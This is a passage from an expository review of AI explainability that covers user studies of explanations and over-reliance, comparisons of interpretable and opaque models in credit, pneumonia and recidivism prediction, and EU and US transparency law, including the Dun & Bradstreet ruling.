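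The overall scores did not show the pattern in the loan officer example. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people found those reviews easy and could see the system's mistakes for themselves.

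Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which design worked. On the logic questions, 63% of people who saw one style of explanation called the system's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on 457 clinicians, who read descriptions of patients and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. Each clinician then saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray.

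Healthcare Dive and Physician's Weekly (2023) report these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost because of the biased model, and that improvement was not statistically significant.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, gives the example of a model that supposedly detected pneumonia but actually predicted age. Its explanation highlighted bones, which can indicate a patient's age but not a lung infection. Clinicians therefore had a reasonable chance to spot the problem, yet some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

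In that example, some clinicians followed the model even though the explanation pointed to an irrelevant reason. This casts doubt on the argument in *Critical Engagement* that a doctor who can see a model's reasons will know when to overrule it. The argument might still hold for explanations in words, since "this prediction relies on bone density" is harder to overlook than a coloured patch, but the experiment didn't test that.

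In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

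An average across so many kinds of explanation could hide a few that work well. The average still counts against the assumption that adding an explanation to an AI system generally improves decisions. As systems get better, people will also find it harder to improve on their answers. Bansal and colleagues' system answered only 65% of the logic questions correctly, which left many errors for people to catch.

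### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain an answer in fluent prose, which is easier to read than highlighted words or patches. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how such explanations affected 308 people who used a language model's responses to answer factual questions. As in the older experiments, explanations made people more likely to rely on the model, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

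These exceptions suggest that people can use an explanation well if it gives them something to check. A source lets them look up the claim, and they can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. If an explanation is coherent and has no sources, they have little to judge it by except how convincing it sounds.

A 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants read a language model's answers to questions, along with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Their estimates became more accurate when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own level of confidence.

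This may seem to conflict with the preference for simple explanations in Lombrozo's experiments, but she counted causes, not words. A lender could give Ana any of these explanations:

- "You missed a payment."
- "Our assessment considered your full financial profile. A recent missed payment is an established indicator of repayment difficulty, and in your case it was the decisive consideration."
- "Missed payment, short job history, high card balance."

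The second version is the longest but gives the same single cause as the first. The third is much shorter than the second and gives three causes. People could prefer a single cause and also be more confident when they read more words about it. If both tendencies apply to explanations of AI decisions, the second version would be the most persuasive, even if all three causes in the third had affected the score. Researchers could test this by varying the number of causes and the number of words separately.

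In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 people a video of a medical chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less familiar disease. The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust in the migraine diagnosis. The paper concludes that the type of explanation matters more for unfamiliar diseases, but the evidence for temporal arteritis was weak (p = 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold). The study also didn't compare correct diagnoses with incorrect ones, so it couldn't show whether people trusted the chatbot to the right degree.

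Much recent research still measures people's opinions of explanations. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of six explanation styles for decisions such as loan refusals, and found that the preferred style varied with the person and the situation. Bansal and colleagues' questionnaire results suggest that the best-liked style may not lead to the best decisions.

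### Making people think before they accept

If people accept advice too readily, designers can have them form their own view before they see the advice. In the apartment experiments, showing people the model's weights no longer did harm when they had already priced every apartment themselves. This comparison is only suggestive, because the third experiment differed from the first two in other ways, such as not asking people to guess the model's prediction.

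In a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it and some had to click a button to get it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing the advice and explanation straight away. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

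Making people decide before they see the AI's advice also takes time. If a loan officer has to assess every application before she sees the score, the score doesn't reduce her work, and she may enter a careless first answer just to see the advice. A lender could require this step only for refusals or large loans, where mistakes matter most.

Warnings take less effort, and the message about unusual apartments improved people's estimates whether or not they could see the weights. But the researchers already knew which apartments the model would get wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. This second model would miss some, and officers might become less careful with applications without a warning.

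Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for both answers when the system's confidence fell below a threshold, which was about 89% for the reviews. People became less likely to agree with the system in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. To do better, they had to disagree when the system was wrong and also know the right answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking the system easier than doing the task alone. Their participants solved mazes with an AI's help. On hard mazes, following the route in an explanation to see whether it hit a wall took less effort than finding a route from scratch. Explanations can make some lending decisions easier to check in the same way. If the explanation is "The application shows a missed payment in May", a loan officer can check the record in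 a minute, but if it is "Missed payment: −0.5", she has nothing to compare the number with.

### Which of the claimed benefits hold up

The ability to plan has the clearest support among the claimed benefits of transparency. People predicted the model best when it was small and they could see how it worked. Ana could do the same with the lender's three-line table. The result doesn't extend to a post-hoc summary of a large network, because she might learn to predict the summary and still be wrong about the network.

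Whether explanations help people find errors depends on who is looking. A specialist with time to examine a whole model can find a fault such as the overvalued bathrooms. People who handle one case after another often miss such faults, even when the explanation shows them. A lender that wants to catch errors should therefore have someone examine the model before release rather than rely on its loan officers to notice them on the job.

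The experiments give little support to the claim that explanations produce warranted trust, meaning that people accept more of a system's good advice and less of its bad advice. In several of these studies, people accepted more of both. Explanations that people can check are the main exception, and stating how confident the system is may work as well with less effort.

The clinicians' results also suggest that explaining individual cases does little to protect against bias. Comparing outcomes across groups remains the better way to assess fairness.

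None of these experiments tested contestability or accountability, because the participants made or judged decisions rather than challenging decisions about themselves. Ana has more reason than a busy loan officer to read an explanation closely, and she knows whether she made the payment in May. A lender could test contestability by putting mistakes into volunteers' records, refusing them practice loans, explaining the refusal to only half of them, and counting how many in each half got the mistake corrected.

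## Comparisons of interpretable models with opaque ones

Ana's lender could avoid many of the problems described so far by keeping its points table. It wouldn't need LIME to explain the table, and customers wouldn't have to wonder whether the explanation matched the model. Lenders usually switch to a network because it predicts repayment better, so Ana's lender needs to know how much accuracy it would gain.

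Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that the gain is often nothing. Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University, and her essay, which a journal published in 2019, is the best-known case for interpretable models. It runs like this:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model that imitates the first. If it matched the first model everywhere, the lender could throw the first model away and use the explanation.
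2. If it doesn't match everywhere, it is wrong about some people, and the person who receives it can't tell whether she is one of them.
3. An interpretable model needs no imitation, because people can read the calculation that produced the decision.
4. For many high-stakes decisions, some interpretable model is as accurate as the best opaque one.
5. Organisations should therefore use interpretable models for those decisions.

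Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in American data. An imitation that used race could match the model's predictions for most defendants. It would attribute a Black man's predicted rearrest to his race, although the model never used race.

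An explanation can cover one decision without imitating the whole model. A lender can check the claim "A clean payment record would have reversed this refusal" by running the network again with that change. Rudin's own group has built a program that finds short rules with no known exceptions. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) gives the example of a rejected applicant whose credit accounts were less than 48 months old on average. The model had predicted default for all 594 other past applicants like that. The program needs only a model's outputs, so it works on opaque models too. Its rules averaged fewer than three conditions, but a new applicant could be an exception to one. Rudin and her colleagues call the rules summaries, because they describe a pattern in the model's outputs and not how it computed them.

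So the first two steps don't rule out every post-hoc explanation. The argument depends much more on the fourth step, which researchers can test by comparing models on the same data.

### The model that thought asthma was good for pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, involving several institutions, that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients.

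The most accurate models were neural networks. The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without hospital treatment, but intensive care reduces this to 5%, while 11% of other patients die. The records contain only the 5% and 11% death rates, so a model trained on them will rate patients with asthma as low risk. A hospital that follows the model will send these patients home, where 20% of them will die.

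The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression, which adds up one weighted term per input, even though it was less accurate. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

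Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a model called a GA2M. It calculates a risk score:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a graph that shows how many points to add for each value of one input, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ is a coloured grid that does the same for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. The formula 1/(1 + e^−score) turns the score into a probability. A patient with a score of −2.2 has about a 10% chance of dying. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and a score of −1.2 means a chance of about 23%.

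The table compares the AUCs of this model and others on predicting pneumonia deaths, and on a larger task, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. For pneumonia, the AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
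|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (readable) | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| One graph per input (readable) | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M (readable graph by graph) | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The old neural network isn't in the table, but it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia dataset, which puts it roughly level with the GA2M.

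The GA2M also learned the asthma pattern, and anyone looking at the asthma graph could see it. A doctor could delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk, probably for the same reason, and the original project had missed both. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because whoever entered the data had coded every normal heart rate as zero.

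Measuring accuracy would not have revealed these faults. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that used the asthma rule would do well on them, and a corrected model might do slightly worse. This is a problem for London's view that careful testing can replace understanding. A clinical trial might have revealed the mistake, but only after the hospital had sent some patients with asthma home.

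Finding errors by reading the model still depends on the reader's knowledge. Doctors knew that asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. If the model had learned something false that sounded plausible, they would probably have left it in.

### Three rules against 130 questions

COMPAS, the reoffending score, requires answers to more than 130 questions. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wanted to know whether a short list of rules could predict as well. They used the data that ProPublica had collected on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and their program produced this list:

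- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The program, called CORELS, looks for the list that makes this total as small as possible:

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

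Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005 for their accuracy comparison, so an extra rule was worth adding only if it corrected at least 0.5% of the training cases. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so as the program builds a list, it calculates the lowest total that any completed version could have. If it has already found a list with a lower total, it discards every list that starts the same way. When the search finishes, the program has proved that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower total.

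Across ten test sets, lists like this were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest. The results varied by almost two percentage points from one test set to another, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either is more accurate. Even a list that used only age and previous offences did about as well.

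This comparison is weaker evidence against complex models than it may seem, because COMPAS is a fairly simple model that its owner keeps secret. Rudin points out that experts designed it by hand. The comparison shows that courts gain little from the secrecy and the long questionnaire. The evidence about complexity comes from the other methods in the same experiment, including random forests and boosted trees, none of which differed significantly from the rule list. However, Angelino and colleagues ran most of these methods on default settings, and careful tuning might have helped a little.

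A long questionnaire also creates more chances for mistakes. If a clerk enters each answer wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 answers is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For the three facts in the rule list, it is about 3%.

Being short does not make the rule list fair. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicted arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The reason is easier to find than with COMPAS, because the list uses almost nothing but age and previous offences. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more previous offences on average (4.4 against 2.6).

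Anyone can also see the oddities in the rules. A 20-year-old woman with three previous offences is predicted not to be arrested, but the prediction changes to arrest when she turns 21. A 19-year-old man is predicted to be arrested even if he has no previous offences. A defence lawyer could easily attack either rule. Since the predictions are wrong for a third of defendants, a judge who can see how crude the rules are may be less inclined to defer to them.

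### The 2018 credit challenge

The third comparison is closest to Ana's case. In 2018, the Fair Isaac Corporation, whose FICO credit scores many American lenders use, held a public competition in explainable machine learning. It supplied about 10,000 homeowners' applications for a line of credit, with 23 facts about each. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it.

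Rudin's team built a readable model instead. It sorts the 23 facts into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group has its own small points table, which gives a probability of default, and the model combines the ten probabilities in a weighted sum. For example, one of the facts is a risk estimate from an outside source, where higher is better. An applicant with an estimate of 33 gets

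0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 risk points,

because she falls below all four of the model's thresholds (64, 71, 76 and 81). The last number applies to everyone whose estimate is on file. An applicant with an estimate of 73 is below only the thresholds of 76 and 81, so she gets 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 0.269. The team required the points for each threshold to be zero or more, which guarantees that a better estimate never makes an applicant look riskier.

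The team later published a comparison with other models. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* gives these accuracies, among others:

| Model | Original inputs | Inputs divided into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's team's model (readable) | – | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression (readable) | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Single decision tree (readable if small) | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| XGBoost, a form of boosted trees (opaque) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
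| Two-layer neural network (opaque) | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Eight-layer neural network (opaque) | 67.4% | 72.2% |

Data preparation made more difference than the choice of model. Dividing the inputs into ranges, such as "below 64" and "below 71", improved XGBoost by 2.3 points and the eight-layer network by 4.8. After that, the readable model was ahead of XGBoost by only 0.6 points, well within the variation between test sets. On the original inputs, however, XGBoost beat logistic regression by a point. Some of the benefit of a complex model therefore comes from replacing work that an analyst could do by hand.

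The people who designed the readable model also ran this comparison, and a specialist in XGBoost might have got better results from it. But a large gap from tuning would be surprising, because so many different methods finished so close together. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which describes the competition entry, offers a reason for the similar results. Each of the 23 inputs already means something to a person, and most methods tend to perform about equally well on such data.

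Fair Isaac gave the team a recognition award, but the model is still much harder to follow than Ana's three-line table. She would need the team's interactive website, which displays every step of the calculation, or a loan officer willing to explain it patiently.

Rudin reports something similar from a project to predict electrical failures under the streets of New York. On a fixed dataset, the methods differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and fixing those mistakes. If an analyst can do this with a readable model but not with an opaque one, the readable model may end up more accurate.

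### Why there may be a simple model to find

Rudin doesn't claim that the world is simple. She argues instead that finite data usually leave room for many models that are about equally accurate, and that a large enough collection of them will probably include a simple one. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A model f belongs to it if

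L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ,

where L is a model's error on the data, f* is the model with the lowest error of all those under consideration, and θ is how much extra error the user will accept.

The credit results can illustrate the set, although its formal definition normally uses errors on the training data. The readable model has the lowest error in the table, 26.2%. If a lender accepts one extra percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 27.2% or less. With the divided inputs, XGBoost, logistic regression and the two-layer network also qualify, while the single decision tree, at 28.8%, does not. Choosing any of the four adds at most one percentage point of error, so the lender may as well choose one it can explain. However, the four won't agree about every applicant. If Ana's application is borderline, her refusal may depend on which model the lender chose.

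A simple model is more likely to be in the set when the outcome depends heavily on things that nobody recorded. Suppose a quarter of borrowers will do the opposite of what their records suggest, because they lose a job or receive an inheritance. No model can get its error below about 25%. If a points table has an error of 27%, a network can reduce it by only about two percentage points. A photograph of a dog, by contrast, contains nearly everything needed to recognise the dog, so a model that captures more detail can keep improving.

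*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, the Rashomon set contains simpler models. It also defines the Rashomon ratio, the share of the models under consideration that are in the set. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) calculated this ratio for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models were allowed to become more complex.

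A high ratio means only that many models of a given kind are nearly as good as the best of that kind. The best short tree may still be worse than the best network. The theory gives a lender a reason to look for a simple model and some idea of when the search is likely to succeed, but the lender still has to train the models and compare them.

### Where simple models lose

The pneumonia project itself contains a counterexample. On another of its datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. That gap is large enough that, in 100 random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the network would rank about nine more pairs correctly. A GA2M might have closed the gap, but Caruana and colleagues didn't test one on that dataset.

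Their readmission results show a different drawback. The GA2M almost exactly matched the boosted trees, but it used 3,956 inputs and had 4,456 terms. At ten seconds per graph, looking through them all would take more than 12 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead looked at individual patients and listed the few terms that mattered most for each. This is a faithful account of one prediction, since the model works by adding up those terms. But it gives up the main benefit of the pneumonia model, that doctors could look through everything it had learned and spot the mistakes.

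Larger benchmarks have produced mixed results. TabArena, which Nick Erickson and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares methods on 51 tabular datasets. Boosted trees, neural networks and pretrained models did best. The explainable boosting machine, a newer version of the GA2M, came behind them, and plain linear models did much worse. However, TabArena's main ranking depends on how often one method beats another, so a method can rank low even if it usually loses by margins too small to matter. The same year, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of interpretable additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

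Pretrained models may change how interpretable models compare with opaque ones. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2025, is a network trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table of up to about 10,000 rows, it makes predictions within seconds, and it outperformed the earlier methods they tested. The three comparisons that supporters of interpretable models cite most often all predate TabPFN. They show that simple models could match the opaque models of their time, but someone needs to repeat them with current models.

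No short model performs nearly as well as an opaque one on pictures or text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a table assigning points to pixels would be useless even if it were accurate. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in image recognition. Leonelli (2026) makes the same point about language in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, writing that "[o]ne cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree."

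Leonelli proposes limiting what the language model does. He imagines an office that decides who is eligible for a benefit. A language model reads the claimant's documents and suggests values for a fixed list of facts, such as income, residency and employment status. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the facts depend on one another, with probabilities attached, then calculates the result. Experts draw up the diagram in advance, so a claimant can point to the part she disagrees with. If the suggested facts don't fit together, the system prompts the language model to check again.

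Ana's lender could do the same with her application. A language model would read her bank statements and fill in the three lines of the points table, and the lender would use the table to decide. Ana could then check three facts instead of a network. Leonelli calls the reading the least certain part of his design. If the language model mistakes a refund for a missed payment, the lender will refuse her over a payment she never missed. His proposal is also still conceptual and has no accuracy figures. But it shows that a lender with messy documents doesn't have to use either a decision tree or a language model for the whole job.

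### Networks built to be readable

Other researchers have tried to make the network itself easier to follow. Rudin describes a design that classifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of the training photographs. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it matches the head to one sparrow's head and the throat to another's, then adds up the similarity scores. These comparisons produce the answer rather than being added afterwards to explain it, and she reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. However, the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a user can see that it matched two heads but not whether it was comparing their colour, their shape or the lighting.

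Concept bottleneck models base their predictions on named concepts. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained networks to predict a list of concepts that people had chosen, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then to identify a bird's species from those concepts alone. Their best version identified about 80% of photographs correctly across 200 species, compared with about 82% for an ordinary network. On X-rays of arthritic knees, where the concepts were signs that radiologists look for, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. A doctor who sees that the network has misjudged a sign can correct that sign and get a new prediction.

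This approach works only if someone can list the relevant concepts in advance and label thousands of examples. Later studies found that the concept scores can carry extra information. For example, a network might output "wing colour: 0.73", where the exact number also encodes something about the background. The explanation would then be unfaithful, even though the designers had built it into the model.

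In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do a given task. One task was to end a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. The part that did this was small enough to draw. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and an attention step copied that information to the end of the text. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

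Gao and colleagues estimate that an interpretable model like theirs needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao told *MIT Technology Review* that theirs was at best about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Larger models improved the balance between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping the models' parts readable at larger sizes.

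Guide Labs, a start-up, claims a much smaller loss of capability. Its chief executive is Julius Adebayo, who led the tests of saliency maps described earlier. In February 2026, the company released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts. It says the model has about 90% of the capability of comparable models. That figure is the company's own, and the labels can be as misleading as those on features from a sparse autoencoder. Even if the figure and the labels are accurate, the model is small compared with the leading ones, and the loss might be different at their size.

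### What a lender would give up

For decisions like Ana's, building transparency in seems to sacrifice little accuracy. The data consist of a few dozen facts that already mean something to people, and much of what determines the outcome isn't in the records. In the comparisons on credit, rearrest and pneumonia deaths, the best readable model predicted at least as well as the opaque ones. Newer pretrained models might predict better than readable ones, but the difference would have to be fairly large to justify an explanation problem that nobody has solved.

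With thousands of inputs, as in the readmission data, a readable model can keep its accuracy, but people can no longer read all of it. In image recognition, the loss of accuracy depends on whether experts can name what they look for. There was no loss for the knee X-rays and a loss of about two points for the birds. The loss is unknown for tasks where nobody can list what to look for. For general-purpose language models, estimates of the loss range from severe, based on OpenAI's figures, to modest, as claimed by a company with a product to promote.

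A small difference in accuracy still affects people. If a network is right about one more application in every hundred than the points table, a lender with 10,000 applicants a year makes 100 fewer mistakes by using it. Some of those mistakes would have been the points table wrongly refusing people like Ana. But people can also find mistakes in a model because they can read it, and as the asthma rule showed, an accuracy score from old data doesn't count those mistakes.

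Rudin proposes two rules for organisations in this position. The stricter one would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This is hard to enforce because a company that doesn't look for an interpretable model won't find one. CORELS can prove that no rule list is better than the one it found, even for fairly large problems, but the proof doesn't cover other kinds of interpretable model. Rudin's milder rule would make anyone who introduces an opaque model report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An analyst at the lender would have to spend some time seriously trying to build an interpretable model, including preparing the inputs. The lender and its regulator would then know how much accuracy, if any, the lender gained by using a model it couldn't explain to Ana.

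## Transparency requirements in law, court cases and engineering practice

Lenders don't yet have to follow either of Rudin's rules, but lawmakers have created other transparency duties. Some apply while a company is building a system, so a regulator could in principle enforce them before the system refuses anyone. Others apply only after a decision, when someone like Ana asks for the reasons.

### A design duty that starts in December 2027

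The clearest design duty is in Article 13 of the AI Act, a 2024 EU law that puts most of its obligations on "high-risk" systems. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, companies that develop these systems ("providers") must make them "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use the systems. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, "when appropriate", how well it works for particular groups.

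Article 13 doesn't specify how much transparency is sufficient or how to measure it. The provider can choose between an interpretable model and a post-hoc explanation, and must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, matches "explainability techniques" to several parts of the article. A provider might therefore add SHAP and assume it has met the requirement, even though SHAP's numbers may be no better than guesses for some of the questions a loan officer would ask.

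Article 13 also doesn't help Ana directly, because the information goes to the deployer. The article makes most sense when a bank buys a scoring system from a software company. A lender that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it would be writing the instructions for itself.

Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier (National Law Review, 2026) and delayed it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. There is therefore no record yet of how well the duty works.

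The credit entry in Annex III covers models that refuse people loans, but it excludes systems that detect financial fraud, such as a model that blocks someone's card while they are abroad.

### What a lender must tell someone it refuses

Ana's rights come from a much older American law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to give its decision. If it refuses Ana, it must give specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" isn't specific enough. The reasons must be the main ones for the refusal and describe factors the lender actually scored.

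The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it affected the decision, so Ana's notice could read "payment record; length of employment" without telling her which of the two to work on.

Under the commentary, a lender can choose the main reasons from a scoring system by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. The two methods can give different answers for Ana. Everyone who passes has the full 4 points for a clean payment record, so her missed payment is her biggest shortfall compared with people who only just passed.

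Now suppose this lender mostly serves people with troubled credit. Only 40% of applicants have a clean payment record, but 90% have been in their job for two years. The average applicant gets 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points for payments and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points for the job. Ana has 0 for both, so she is further below average on the job. Her short time in it becomes the leading reason, although two years in the job would still leave her one point short. Shapley values also depend on the choice of reference in this way, and here the regulator's commentary allows either choice.

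The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders not to use a model so complex that they couldn't give specific and accurate reasons for its refusals. In 2023 it added that lenders couldn't tick the closest reason on a sample form if the real reason was something else. The circulars only set out the bureau's reading of the law, and they may no longer be in effect, because the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give accurate reasons doesn't depend on them, because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

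In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement and that seriously affect them. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a credit agency cannot avoid the rules by arguing that it only produces the score and that the lender makes the decision.

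Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation makes using a high-risk system's output, including some where a person is in charge. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This may fall short of explaining how the model worked. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right, so AlgoSoc argues that it may add little to the GDPR. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for the explanations to be good enough for people to challenge decisions.

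It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus didn't postpone it, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions that weren't postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, and an applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring. The GDPR may also change, since Freshfields (2026) expects agreement in the first half of 2027 on a separate package covering data and cybersecurity.

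### A dispute over a €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave the most detailed ruling on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her credit too poor.

CK asked the agency how it had reached this result. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, so either the score or the explanation seemed to have little to do with her refusal.

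The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to tell CK more. The agency went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. The city of Vienna was supposed to enforce that judgment but decided the agency had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing more. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges that received the same value. The expert thought CK should also get a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

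The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company must provide this explanation even if its system is complex, and the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either one. In Gilpin and colleagues' terms, both would be complete but not interpretable.

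The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. A good argument for refusing CK, written by a second model as Muralidharan and Savulescu propose, would not meet this standard unless it matched how the agency had assessed her.

So the Court requires an explanation to be both faithful and simple, and it is hard to explain a complex model in a way that is both. The Court didn't discuss what should happen if a model has no such explanation. But it suggested that a national court could accept an account of how the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Ana's lender could write, "You would have got this loan with no missed payment in the past twelve months." This is short, and the lender can check it by running the model again. However, it covers only one alternative, and it wouldn't reveal that Ana's postcode had also counted against her in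 a network's decision.

The ruling also affects design, even though the duty applies after a decision. A lender that can't use complexity as an excuse needs to know before releasing a model that it will be able to explain the refusals. The American bureau drew the same conclusion in its 2022 circular.

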